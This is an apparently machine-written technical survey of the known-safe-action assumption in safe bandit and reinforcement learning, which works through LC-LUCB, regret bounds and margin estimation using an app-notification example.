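# The known safe action in safe learning: how realistic the assumption is and how it can be relaxed

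## What a known safe action is and why safe learning assumes one

Safe learning is the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that learn by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm below a limit, both during and after the trials. An ordinary learning algorithm finds out what an action does by trying it, but in safe learning the trial itself can exceed the limit. Most algorithms that are guaranteed never to exceed it therefore start from an action already known to be safe. They are useful only where such an action exists and the learner knows as much about it as the algorithm requires.

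### Learning under a limit

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a company tuning how its app notifies users. The company can vary the number, timing and content of the messages. Each time it picks a plan for a user, it observes a reward and a cost. The reward is the user's engagement with the app, which the company wants to maximise. The cost is 1 if the user tires of the messages and opts out, and 0 otherwise, so a plan's expected cost is the probability that a user on that plan opts out. A plan is safe if its expected cost is at most τ, a threshold the company sets. Suppose τ is 0.05 and 3 in 100 users opt out under the present plan of one message a day.

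The learner is given τ but not the expected cost of a plan it has never tried. The limit applies to the opt-out probability, so a plan with an opt-out probability of 0.03 remains safe even when a particular user on it opts out.

The problem is a bandit, a series of separate choices, if the choice for one user doesn't affect the next user's situation. But if the same user comes back day after day, and yesterday's five messages have irritated her, each choice changes the next situation, and the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the learner observes a state (here, roughly how irritated the user is), acts, receives a reward and a cost, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

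There may be too many plans to test one by one. Much of the theory therefore describes each action as a list of numbers x (such as messages per day and hour of sending) and assumes that expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of those numbers, ⟨x, θ*⟩ and ⟨x, μ*⟩. The learner does not know the weights θ* and μ*. Under this assumption, testing one plan also gives the learner information about similar plans.

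The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best safe action. It equals the sum over rounds of ⟨x*ₜ − Xₜ, θ*⟩, where Xₜ is the learner's action in round t and x*ₜ is the most rewarding action with an expected cost of at most τ. The comparison excludes unsafe actions, so the learner incurs no regret for rejecting a plan that would double engagement but drive away a tenth of the users. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

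To treat a new plan as safe, the learner needs a confidence bound, which is a limit computed from data that holds with a stated high probability. If 30 of 1,000 users on a plan opt out, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for this, gives 95 per cent confidence that the true opt-out probability is at most about 0.069, which is too high for a threshold of 0.05. With 300 opt-outs among 10,000 users, the bound falls to about 0.042 and the plan passes. With no data, the bound is 1 for every plan.

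A stage-wise constraint must hold in every round, including the first, while a cumulative constraint limits only the total or average over many rounds. The app could meet a cumulative limit of 0.05 by keeping half its users on a plan at 0.03 and the other half on a plan at 0.07, but a stage-wise limit of 0.05 rules out the second plan. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, explain this with a bank account: under a cumulative limit, a method can "bank" low-cost rounds and "spend" them later on risky actions with high rewards. Banking makes little sense for a drug with side effects, another example that Pacchiano and colleagues use, because the first patient gains nothing from a doctor's caution with the five-hundredth.

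A learner under a stage-wise limit must meet the limit in every round, so it needs a known safe action to start with. Under a cumulative limit, it could make up for a bad first action in later rounds.

### The assumption, in five parts

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) consider an MDP in which the limit applies at every time-step. They assume that every state s has a known safe action a₀(s), whose expected cost at each time-step is a known number strictly below τ. In a bandit, which has no states, the usual symbols are x₀ for the safe action and c₀ for its expected cost. The difference τ − c₀ is the safety margin, also called the safety gap, the slack or Slater's gap. For the app's present plan, the margin is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02.

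Amani and colleagues consider the assumption realistic in many practical cases and give two examples: the action that a company's current strategy suggests, and "a very cost-neutral action", which need not bring much reward but has a cost far from the threshold. For the app, the current strategy is one message a day. The cost-neutral action might be to send nothing, which should annoy very few people but also bring very few back. They give these examples without evidence of how common either case is.

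The assumption bundles together five claims, which differ a good deal in how much they ask for:

1. Existence: some action has an expected cost within the limit.
2. Identity: the learner knows which action that is.
3. Availability: the learner can take that action in every round or, in an MDP, has such an action in every state.
4. Strictness: the action's expected cost lies below the threshold and not on it.
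5. Known cost: the learner knows that expected cost exactly.

A company can easily have some of these and lack others. A firm that has sent one message a day for years can keep doing so, but if it kept records for only 1,000 users, then by the arithmetic above it cannot be 95 per cent confident that the plan is safe. A firm with excellent records from one country may have no equivalent plan in the next country it enters.

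### Why the first round needs a safe action

Suppose the app has two plans, A and B. In one possible world, A drives away 20 users in 100 and B drives away 3. In another, the figures are the other way round. The learner has no data when it picks a plan for its first user, so its choice cannot depend on which world it is in. Let p be the probability that it picks A. It breaks the limit with probability p in the world where A is unsafe, and with probability 1 − p in the world where B is unsafe. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and choosing by coin toss makes both exactly a half.

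Therefore, no algorithm can be guaranteed to obey a stage-wise limit with 95 per cent probability in both worlds. The guarantee fails in the first round, before the algorithm has learned anything. With more plans, the probability of breaking the limit can be even higher. If exactly one of n plans is safe and the learner has no idea which, then in at least one of the n possible worlds its first choice breaks the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/n.

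*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar argument, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. The paper groups the ways around this problem into assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for outside help. A known safe action is a form of prior knowledge.

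The argument applies to the existence, identity and availability of a safe plan. If no plan is safe, every choice breaks the limit. If a safe plan exists but the learner cannot identify it, the learner faces the choice between A and B. If the known safe plan becomes unavailable in a later round, the learner again has no plan it knows to be safe, unless its data have certified another. The known safe plan must therefore be available at the start, but this requirement is often weaker later. Availability is harder to ensure in MDPs, because the learner may arrive on day 90 in a state unlike any it has seen.

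None of this justifies assuming that the learner also knows the safe action's cost. A learner that knows A is safe can play it in round one whether the opt-out probability is 0.01 or 0.049. Pacchiano and colleagues write that knowing a safe action is "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round, but that the learner doesn't need to know the action's expected reward and cost. Amani and colleagues likewise don't require this knowledge for MDPs. In both papers, the learner first plays the safe action for a while to estimate the margin.

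A plan with an expected cost of exactly 0.05 obeys the limit forever, but learning requires a safe action whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm and a long enough run, there is a problem on which the regret is at least (1 − r₀) / (21(τ − c₀)²), where r₀ is the safe action's expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and τ − c₀ is the margin between its expected cost and the limit. When r₀ is at most a half and the margin is as small as the order of 1/√T, the regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, so the learner stays safe but its average regret per round does not shrink towards zero.

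Even a safe action with a comfortable margin may not be enough for learning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always safely abstain, for a reward of exactly 0, or commit to an existing policy. In the good world, committing earns 1 every time. In the bad world, the reward from committing falls at a rate L as the input gets further from familiar cases. Suppose all T inputs lie at distance T from the familiar. Then one commitment in the bad world loses LT − 1, never committing in the good world forgoes T, and abstaining reveals nothing about which world the agent is in. If both worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected loss grows in proportion to T whatever it does. Pacchiano and colleagues note the same difficulty for bandits in which the actions have no features in common, because playing the safe action yields no information about the cost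 of any other. The safe action makes the first round safe, but getting beyond it requires some structure that links the actions to one another.

Taken literally, "absolutely necessary" is a little too strong. A learner that knows only that one plan in a thousand is unsafe can pick a plan at random and keep to it. It will then stay within the limit in every round with probability 0.999, even though it can't name a plan that is certainly safe. Knowing that proportion is still knowledge about safety, and the two-world argument shows that the learner must have some. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) says more carefully that, without a strictly safe policy to begin from, deploying arbitrary policies "risks violating constraints".

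The knowledge need not come from experience, either. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the cost that actually occurs rather than the expected cost. Its model assigns zero cost to the zero action and its threshold is positive, so the zero action is always safe. The model therefore seems to supply the knowledge, though the paper presents this as a way of doing without prior knowledge of a safe action.

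Learners that don't know which action is safe lose the safety guarantee in the early rounds. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a strictly safe policy exists but not that the learner knows it. It first estimates such a policy, and it guarantees that every policy is safe only after this estimation phase. Gangrade and Saligrama divide the field by whether a safe action is known. They write that hard enforcement, meaning no violations at all with high probability, is "only achievable" with a known safe action. Soft enforcement doesn't need one, and requires only that the total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

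### How the assumption took its present form

The idea of giving a learner a known fallback is older than this form of the assumption. In conservative bandits, for which Pacchiano and colleagues cite work from 2016 onwards, the learner has a baseline arm or policy and must keep its cumulative reward above a set fraction of the baseline's. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) instead applies the limit in every round, and derives safe actions from other assumptions without naming one in advance. Every action x must satisfy ⟨μ, Bx⟩ ≤ c, where the learner knows the matrix B and the positive number c but not the vector μ. The paper assumes that the origin, x = 0, lies inside the set of actions and that the length of μ is at most a known number S. Since ⟨μ, Bx⟩ can never exceed S‖Bx‖, every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S is safe whatever μ is, and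 the learner starts by choosing actions at random from this small region. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) explains that the origin is then a known safe action, because c is positive. This setting already contains all five parts of the assumption, including the known cost, which is exactly 0 at the origin.

This is mathematically convenient, but it ties the safe action to one point. In the app, x = 0 would naturally mean sending no messages, whereas the company's present plan is a different point. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) gives the learner one arm that is known to be safe but need not be optimal. The safety limit in that paper is a floor on expected reward.

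*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption in full: a known safe action x₀ is available in every round and has a known cost c₀ < τ. A strategy already in use can serve as this action. The paper's upper bound on regret has τ − c₀ in the denominator, so the bound grows as the safe action's cost approaches τ. The paper also explains, in a remark, how to drop the assumption that c₀ is known.

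Their constraint is also looser, which affects the two-world argument. It limits the expected cost of the learner's randomised policy in each round, not the expected cost of the action it produces. If the bad plan has an expected cost of 0.20 and the safe one 0.03, a coin toss between plans A and B has an expected cost of 0.115 in either world, well over the threshold of 0.05. If the bad plan's expected cost were 0.06 instead, the toss would come to 0.045 in either world, and the learner would have a known safe policy without knowing which plan was safe. With this kind of constraint, the argument holds only when the unsafe plan is above the threshold by more than the safe plan is below it.

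In 2021 Amani and colleagues extended the assumption to MDPs, where it is more demanding. Most earlier work on safety in MDPs had limited the expected total cost over a whole episode (a cumulative constraint). Amani and colleagues limited the cost at every time-step, so they needed a known safe action for every state, with a known cost for every combination of state and time-step. The learner's owner therefore has to vouch for an action in every state the learner could reach, including states nobody has yet seen, rather than for a single action as in a bandit.

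The assumption is still widely used. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, describe access to a known, strictly safe baseline action as "standard practice" when the constraint applies in every round. Their learner is given the action and the threshold but not the margin, so it computes a lower confidence bound on the margin from the costs it observes.

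## How a learner explores outward from the safe action

A learner that plays only its safe action stays within the limit but never finds out whether anything better exists. To improve, it must try actions whose costs it doesn't know, and under a stage-wise limit it needs strong evidence that an action is safe before first playing it. Pacchiano and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB). UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard bandit method in which the learner plays the action with the highest plausible reward given its data. LC-LUCB also rules out any action whose cost could plausibly exceed the limit. It applies where expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of the numbers that describe an action. In its basic form, the learner knows the safe action's expected cost c₀ and expected reward r₀.

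### One round of LC-LUCB

Suppose a notification plan is a pair of numbers, the daytime and night-time messages a user gets per day. The company's present plan, x₀ = (1, 0), has an opt-out probability of 0.03, which is below the threshold τ = 0.05. The company wants to add a message every night, which is the plan (1, 1). Plans in between are also possible, such as (1, 0.5), which adds a message every other night.

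The learner first subtracts the part of the cost that it already knows. Because costs are weighted sums, an opt-out probability of 0.03 for one daytime message means that the weight on daytime messages is 0.03 in every plan. Only the weight on night-time messages is unknown. In general, LC-LUCB splits each action x into a component parallel to x₀ and a component perpendicular to it. If the parallel component is k times x₀, its cost is k times c₀, and the learner subtracts this amount from each observed cost. For a user on the plan (1, 0.5), the remainder is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 if she opts out and 0 − 0.03 = −0.03 if she stays. Over many users, the average remainder approaches the cost of half a night-time message a day.

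The learner then fits weights to these remainders by least squares, with a small penalty λ on large weights so that an estimate exists even when there is little data. For the app, the estimated weight on night-time messages is Σ nₛ(Cₛ − 0.03) / (λ + Σ nₛ²), where nₛ is the number of night-time messages per day in round s and Cₛ is the observed cost. The learner builds a confidence set around the estimated weights using a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori and others proved in 2011. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance, the true weights lie inside the set in every round. The safety guarantee therefore covers the whole run, however many rounds it has.

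With the confidence set in hand, the learner works out the highest plausible cost of each action:

⟨x, e₀⟩c₀/‖x₀‖ + ⟨x⊥, μ̂⟩ + β‖x⊥‖

Here e₀ is x₀ scaled to length 1, x⊥ is the component of x at right angles to x₀, and μ̂ is the estimate of the unknown weights. The first term is the known cost, the second is the estimated cost of x⊥, and the third is the uncertainty in that estimate. The length ‖x⊥‖ in the third term is weighted and shrinks as the learner collects data in the direction of x⊥. The learner keeps only the actions for which the sum is at most τ. If, given the data so far, a night-time message could cost as much as 0.10, the plan (1, n) could cost up to 0.03 + 0.10n, so the learner may send a night-time message at most once every five days. When that upper limit falls to 0.04, it may send one every other day, and at 0.02, one every night.

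Finally, the learner plays the action with the highest plausible reward among those it has kept. It observes the reward and the cost, adds them to its data, and starts again.

The safe action always passes the cost test. It has no component at right angles to itself, so neither the learner's estimate for those directions nor the uncertainty in it enters the sum, and the action's highest plausible cost is exactly c₀ in every round. This requires the learner to know c₀. Otherwise, it would have to estimate the cost along x₀ too, and the safe action's cost would be uncertain.

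A learner that knows c₀ has little reason to play the safe action, because doing so teaches it nothing new about costs. In the example, it can send a night-time message every five days from the first round. The learner uses the safe action mainly as a fixed point from which to measure how far it may go.

### How far towards the best action

Let x* be the best safe action, and suppose the learner can't yet prove it safe. The learner can still move part of the way towards it, to the mixture γx* + (1 − γ)x₀ with γ between 0 and 1. The largest γ it can use depends on the margin τ − c₀ and on C, the remaining uncertainty about the cost of x*.

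The true cost of x* is at most τ. The learner's estimate may exceed the truth by as much as C, and the learner then adds another C for safety, so the highest plausible cost of x* is at most τ + 2C. At x₀ the highest plausible cost is c₀, with no uncertainty. Between the two points it rises in a straight line, because the uncertainty grows in proportion to the distance from x₀. A line that climbs from c₀ to τ + 2C reaches τ after a fraction (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2C) of its length. The learner can therefore always go at least that far:

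γ ≥ margin / (margin + 2C)

| | C = 0.3 | C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.2 | γ ≥ 0.25 | γ ≥ 0.67 |
| Margin 0.02 | γ ≥ 0.03 | γ ≥ 0.17 |

With a margin of 0.2, the learner can start 25 per cent of the way out and reach 67 per cent once C has fallen to 0.05. With the app's margin of 0.02, the same fall in uncertainty takes it only from 3 per cent to 17 per cent.

Short steps also give the learner less information. One night-time message every five days changes the opt-out probability by only a fifth as much as one every night, while the chance variation between users stays about the same. To measure an effect five times smaller through the same noise, the learner needs 25 times as many users. Likewise, a round with n night-time messages adds n² to the denominator of the least-squares formula, so a step with γ = 0.25 carries a sixteenth of the information of a full step, and a step with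 γ = 0.03 carries about a thousandth. A learner with a small margin therefore begins with short, uninformative steps, although each one helps to make the next a little longer.

### The reward bonus

The learner must also choose to take these steps, and the ordinary UCB rule doesn't ensure that it will. Suppose that the present plan has a reward of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and that the nightly plan would bring 0.9. The app also has a new wording for its daytime message, which can't be combined with night-time messages. Thorough testing has shown that the wording is safe and has a reward of 0.55. With a margin of 0.02 and C = 0.3, the learner may go 3.2 per cent of the way towards the nightly plan. Even if it estimates that plan's reward at the maximum of 1, its estimate for the permitted step is only 0.5 + 0.032 × 0.5 = 0.516, which is less than 0.55. It will therefore choose the new wording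 in every round, gather no data on night-time messages, and never become able to send more of them.

LC-LUCB avoids this by exaggerating the uncertainty about rewards. The highest plausible reward of an action is its estimated reward plus an uncertainty term, and LC-LUCB multiplies that term by a factor αᵣ greater than 1. This makes actions the learner knows little about look more attractive than under the ordinary rule. The confidence set for costs keeps its normal size. Pacchiano and colleagues call this asymmetric scaling.

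The right value of αᵣ follows from the mixing argument. Let Δ be the difference in reward between x* and x₀. By going only a fraction γ of the way, the learner gives up (1 − γ)Δ in reward. The uncertainty about the reward of x* is at least C, so the exaggeration raises the apparent value of the partial step by at least (αᵣ − 1)γC. If the increase covers the loss, the step looks at least as good as x* really is:

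(αᵣ − 1)γC ≥ (1 − γ)Δ

At the smallest γ that the mixing argument allows, (1 − γ)/γ equals 2C/(τ − c₀). Substituting this makes C cancel from both sides and leaves αᵣ ≥ 1 + 2Δ/(τ − c₀). The cancellation is convenient because it means that one fixed value of αᵣ works in every round, whether the learner knows almost nothing or almost everything. The learner doesn't know Δ, but since no reward exceeds 1, Δ can't exceed 1 − r₀. LC-LUCB therefore uses

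αᵣ = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)

When r₀ is 0.5, the factor is 3 at a margin of 0.5, 21 at a margin of 0.05, and 51 at the app's margin of 0.02. A factor of 51 is enough to solve the problem of the new wording, because the small step towards the nightly plan now looks worth about 1.0, well above 0.55.

The factor 1 − r₀ was added later. In their 2020 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues used 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), which does not account for how good the safe action already is. The two formulas differ most when little is left to gain. With r₀ = 0.95 and a margin τ − c₀ of 0.05, the 2020 formula gives 41 and the newer one gives 3.

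### What a small margin costs

The bonus has a price, which appears in the bound on regret. Pacchiano and colleagues split each round's regret into two differences: the reward of x* minus the apparent value of the action played, and that apparent value minus the action's true reward. Thanks to the bonus, the apparent value is never below the reward of x*, so the first difference is never positive. The second is in proportion to αᵣ times the learner's uncertainty about the action it plays. Each play reduces that uncertainty, and over T rounds the total grows only like √T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

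αᵣ β_T √(2Td log(1 + TL²/λ))

where d is the number of numbers that describe an action, L is the greatest length an action can have, and β_T is the width of the confidence set, which grows roughly like √d. Leaving out logarithms, this is of the order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T. Without a safety limit, the corresponding bound for UCB methods is d√T, so the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) measures what safety adds. The larger the ratio, the harder the problem. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the theorem is clear.)

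The bound on average regret per round falls like αᵣ/√T, so to guarantee the same average, the learner with a margin of 0.05 (αᵣ = 21) needs (21/3)² = 49 times as many rounds as the learner with a margin of 0.5 (αᵣ = 3). The actual difference on a particular problem may be much smaller.

The same algorithm can handle several limits at once, for instance on opt-outs and on complaints, by using a separate cost estimate for each. The smallest margin then replaces τ − c₀ in the bonus and in the bound, so a safe action that is far below nine limits but just under the tenth counts as having a small margin.

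A cleverer algorithm could not entirely avoid the dependence on the margin, because Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound on regret contains the term (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²). The full bound is the larger of this term and d√T/(8e²), which is the regret from learning in any linear bandit. The margin term comes from a pair of problems that differ only in the cost of one action.

In a numerical example of the construction, the threshold is 0.5 and the safe action has a cost of 0.4 and a reward of 0.3, so the margin is 0.1. A risky action has a cost of 0.7 and a reward of 1. A doubtful action has a reward of 0.6, and its cost is 0.7 in one world and 0.4 in the other. The learner may play mixtures, and the threshold applies to the cost of the mixture. If the doubtful action costs 0.7, the best choice is two thirds safe and one third risky, with a reward of about 0.53. If it costs 0.4, the best choice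 is two thirds doubtful and one third risky, with a reward of about 0.73.

To do well in both worlds, the learner must find out which one it is in, and it can do so only by playing the doubtful action. That action's costs in the two worlds differ by three times the margin τ − c₀, and the observations are noisy, so the number of plays needed to tell the worlds apart grows like 1/(τ − c₀)². In the world where the doubtful action has cost 0.7, these plays lose reward. Each unit of weight on it requires two units on the safe action to bring the average cost back to 0.5, and those three units together earn 1.2, while the best mixture would earn 1.6.

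When the margin is of the order of 1/√T, the plays needed to tell the worlds apart take up a fixed share of the run. Worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to T when r₀ is at most a half, and Pacchiano and colleagues call learning impossible in this case. With the constants in their theorem, the critical margin is about 0.05 for a run of 10,000 rounds and 0.005 for a million. At that margin, the theorem guarantees a loss of only about a thousandth of the maximum reward per round when r₀ is 0.5, so it matters for how regret grows with T rather than for the size of the loss. The theorem also concerns margins that shrink as the run gets longer. For any fixed positive margin, LC-LUCB's average regret eventually approaches zero.

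In one intermediate case, where the margin is 1/(√d · T^(3/8)) and r₀ is at most 1/2, the regret must grow at least as fast as d·T^(3/4), whereas an unconstrained learner can achieve d√T.

The upper and lower bounds don't match. For a margin of 0.02, r₀ = 0.5 and d = 5, the margin term in the lower bound is about 60, and the ordinary term overtakes it after roughly half a million rounds. From then on the lower bound no longer depends on the margin, while the upper bound still has the multiplier of 51. The two theorems don't settle whether a better algorithm could remove that multiplier in long runs or a better proof could show that it is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the square of the margin is the right power in the lower bound.

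### When no path leads away from the safe action

All of this assumes that the points between x₀ and x* are also actions, a condition called star-convexity. A set is star-convex around x₀ if, for every action a in the set, it also contains the line segment from x₀ to a. Every convex set that contains x₀ is star-convex around it, and so is a set made up only of line segments that meet at x₀.

Amani and colleagues give a two-action example of what goes wrong without this condition. The known safe action has the description (1, 0) and the other action has (0, 1). The weights are (0, 1) for both reward and cost, so the known safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the other has a reward and cost of 1. The cost threshold is 2, so both actions are safe, and the other action is better. But the learner plays the known safe action forever, because doing so gives it information about the first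 weight only, and the cost of the other action depends only on the second.

The numbers in this example are a little careless. The paper elsewhere restricts costs to between 0 and 1, so a learner that knew this would know that no action can exceed the threshold of 2. The example still works with a threshold of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4 for the other action. The learner can't rule out that the other action costs 1, so it must not try it, and it loses a reward of 1 in every round. If the points on the line between the two actions were also available, the learner could immediately play the one halfway along. That point costs at most 0.5, and playing it would soon reveal that the other action is safe too.

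An ordinary multi-armed bandit, in which the actions (or arms) have no features in common, is always in this position, and Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve it under a limit on every action played. Safe exploration therefore depends in practice on whether intermediate actions exist. The app can send a night-time message every other day, but a redesigned home screen may have no partial version to try. Similarly, a doctor can give half the dose of a drug but has no intermediate option between two different drugs.

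Even where halfway points exist, they help only if costs are linear or nearly so. A learner that sees few side effects at half a dose can infer a lot about the full dose if side effects rise in proportion to the dose, but very little if they set in suddenly at three quarters of it. Pacchiano and colleagues extend their work to non-linear rewards and costs, but the extension does not cover a limit on each action. They note that in the non-linear case some safe actions may be impossible to explore safely.

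### Limiting the average cost of a random choice

The obstacle disappears if the limit applies only to the average cost of a randomised choice, not to each action drawn. A learner can always put probability γ on a new action and 1 − γ on the safe one, even when the two have nothing in common. The same mixing argument then works with mixtures of probabilities instead of mixtures of actions.

Suppose the company wants to try the redesigned home screen and knows only that its opt-out probability can't exceed 1. If the company shows the new screen to a randomly chosen share γ of its users, the average opt-out probability is at most 0.03(1 − γ) + γ. This stays within 0.05 if γ is at most 0.02/0.97, or about one user in fifty. If the company later learns from the data that the new screen's opt-out probability is at most 0.10, it can raise the share to 0.02/0.07, or about 29 per cent.

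Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for this kind of limit is OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit). It follows the same steps as LC-LUCB, with the same bonus and a regret bound of the same order, but it chooses among probability distributions over actions. For separate arms they give a simpler version, OPB, which solves a small linear programme in each round. The solution needs at most two arms, typically one whose highest plausible cost is below the threshold and a more rewarding one whose highest plausible cost is above it, in proportions that bring the average to exactly τ. With K arms the regret is at most of the order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · √(KT). Randomising therefore removes the need for a path, although the bound still depends on the margin τ − c₀. Amani and colleagues also drop the star-convexity assumption in a randomised version of their algorithm for MDPs.

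The guarantee is weaker, however, because one user in fifty gets a screen the company knows nothing about, and that user's probability of opting out may be far above 0.05. A company may well accept this, since it cares about its total number of users. With the same numbers, a limit on the average would let a doctor give an untested drug to one patient in fifty. Pacchiano and colleagues justify the looser limit by arguing that a limit on every action often makes the learner overly conservative. The stricter limit does often reduce the reward, but whether the looser one is acceptable depends on who bears the risk.

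The optimisation that OPLB must solve in each round can be intractable for general action sets. LC-LUCB is tractable when the action set consists of finitely many spokes around x₀. The highest plausible reward on a spoke always lies at one end, so the learner only needs to compare x₀ with the furthest point it can prove safe on each spoke.

### Tests in simulation

The evidence on how these algorithms perform comes from small synthetic tests, in which the researchers generate the problem and so know the true costs. Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS, which Moradipari and others proposed in 2019. Safe-LTS uses Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a random set of plausible weights and acts as if they were true. It requires the safe action to be the zero vector, with a cost of 0. In that setting its regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T/τ, about √d times larger than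 LC-LUCB's.

In the main test, actions had ten coordinates. The action set consisted of ten line segments, each running from the zero vector to a different cyclic shift of the vector (0, 1, …, 9) scaled to length 1. The reward weights were the scaled vector, and the cost weights were the same vector in reverse order. The researchers averaged ten runs of each algorithm at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Since the safe action had cost 0, the threshold was also the margin. LC-LUCB stayed within the limit and had lower regret than Safe-LTS at all three thresholds. Learning was harder at lower thresholds, as the theory predicts. The results were similar with three and five coordinates. LC-LUCB also did better on randomly generated problems in which the actions filled a ball around the zero vector.

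The spokes test doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because changing the threshold can also change which safe action is best. With the paper's vectors, the most rewarding action has a cost of about 0.42, so it is safe at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 but not at 0.2.

A test of OPB comes closer to isolating the effect of the margin. It had four arms with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first arm was the known safe one. The fourth arm is the best choice at a threshold of 0.8 and is still just permissible at 0.2, so the best achievable reward is 0.7 in both cases and only the margin changes. Regret was higher at the smaller margin. It also rose as the margin fell in another test, which used 5, 10 or 20 arms with random rewards and costs.

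Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI, their algorithm for MDPs, which applies the same cost test and a similar bonus at every step of an episode. Their synthetic problems had five-dimensional descriptions of states and actions, three steps per episode and a threshold of 0.5. The permitted actions in each state lay on 100 line segments extending from a known safe action. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs.

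They compared SLUCB-QVI with LSVI-UCB, an algorithm by Jin and others (2020) that has no safety mechanism of its own. When LSVI-UCB was given the true cost weights in advance, it earned more reward than SLUCB-QVI, which had to learn them. In a second comparison, LSVI-UCB wasn't given the costs and maximised the reward minus a penalty, equal to the cost times 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95. Heavier penalties led to fewer violations but less reward. SLUCB-QVI had no violations.

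The result is encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The noise in the observed costs had a standard deviation parameter of 0.01, and the threshold was 0.5. In the notification example, where each user either opts out or stays, the standard deviation is about 0.17 at an opt-out probability of 0.03, and the threshold is ten times lower. Amani and colleagues also treated the width of the confidence set as a tuning parameter in their implementations, although their theorem prescribes its value. The absence of violations therefore shows that the algorithm can be safe with a well-chosen width, but doesn't directly test the guarantee.

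## Estimating the safety margin by playing the safe action first

LC-LUCB uses the safe action's expected cost c₀ both in the test that an action must pass before the learner may play it and in the bonus that encourages exploration. A company may be sure that one message a day is acceptable without knowing whether it drives away 1 or 4 of every 100 users. The learner can estimate this by sending one message a day for a while and averaging the costs it observes. The number of users it needs depends on the margin it is trying to measure, so it can't fix that number in advance. Amani and colleagues therefore use the data to decide when to stop.

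### The stopping rule

Their learner runs for K episodes. In a bandit, an episode is a single round, so K is simply the length of the run. Let k be the number of times the learner has played the safe action so far, and ĉ the average of the k costs it has observed. After every play, the learner computes

ĉ + 6√(log K / k)

where log is the natural logarithm. It stops the first time this sum is at most τ, and takes 4√(log K / k) as its estimate of the margin.

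The numbers 6 and 4 come from a confidence bound. For noise of a standard size, the average after k plays lies within 2√(log K / k) of c₀, except with a probability of at most 2/K². The learner checks the average after every play, so the bound has to hold each time. Over K checks, the probabilities of error add up to at most K × 2/K² = 2/K, which is 0.02 per cent when K is 10,000. The rest of the argument assumes that the average stays within the bound at every check, which happens with a probability of at least 1 − 2/K.

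This distance, w = 2√(log K / k), shrinks as k grows. The learner stops when ĉ + 3w ≤ τ and estimates the margin as 2w.

Suppose the learner has just stopped. The true cost c₀ is at most ĉ + w, so c₀ + 2w is at most ĉ + 3w, which is at most τ. The margin τ − c₀ is therefore at least 2w, or 4√(log K / k). Solving for k gives k ≥ 16 log K / (τ − c₀)², so the learner can't stop earlier.

It can't go on for much longer either. The average is at most c₀ + w, so ĉ + 3w is at most c₀ + 4w. Once 4w has shrunk to the size of the margin, this is at most τ and the learner must stop. Since 4w is 8√(log K / k), that happens after 64 log K / (τ − c₀)² plays at the latest. Together,

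16 log K / (τ − c₀)² ≤ k ≤ 64 log K / (τ − c₀)²

The same two limits bound the estimate, 2w. It equals the whole margin at the earliest possible stop and half the margin at the latest, apart from the effect of rounding k to a whole number. Usually the average is close to c₀, so the learner stops when 3w is about equal to the margin. This takes about 36 log K / (τ − c₀)² plays and gives an estimate of about two thirds of the true margin.

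An estimate above the true margin would make the reward bonus too small. The learner might then never try the actions it needs to learn about, like the app that keeps choosing its new wording. An estimate far below the true margin would make the bonus and the regret bound needlessly large. In the MDP algorithm of Amani and colleagues, the bonus multiplier is 1 + 2H/(τ − c₀), where H is the number of time-steps in an episode. With three time-steps and a margin of 0.5, the multiplier is 13. If the learner estimates the margin at 0.25, the multiplier is 25. An estimate between half the true margin and the full margin therefore keeps the bonus large enough and at most about doubles it.

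### How long it takes

For K = 10,000 rounds, log K is about 9.2. With a margin of 0.5, the learner finishes estimating the margin after 590 to 2,360 plays of the safe action. With a margin of 0.1, it needs at least 14,700 plays, so it plays the safe action for the whole run and never explores. The learner can finish estimating in time only if the margin exceeds about 0.12, and it is sure to finish only if the margin exceeds about 0.24.

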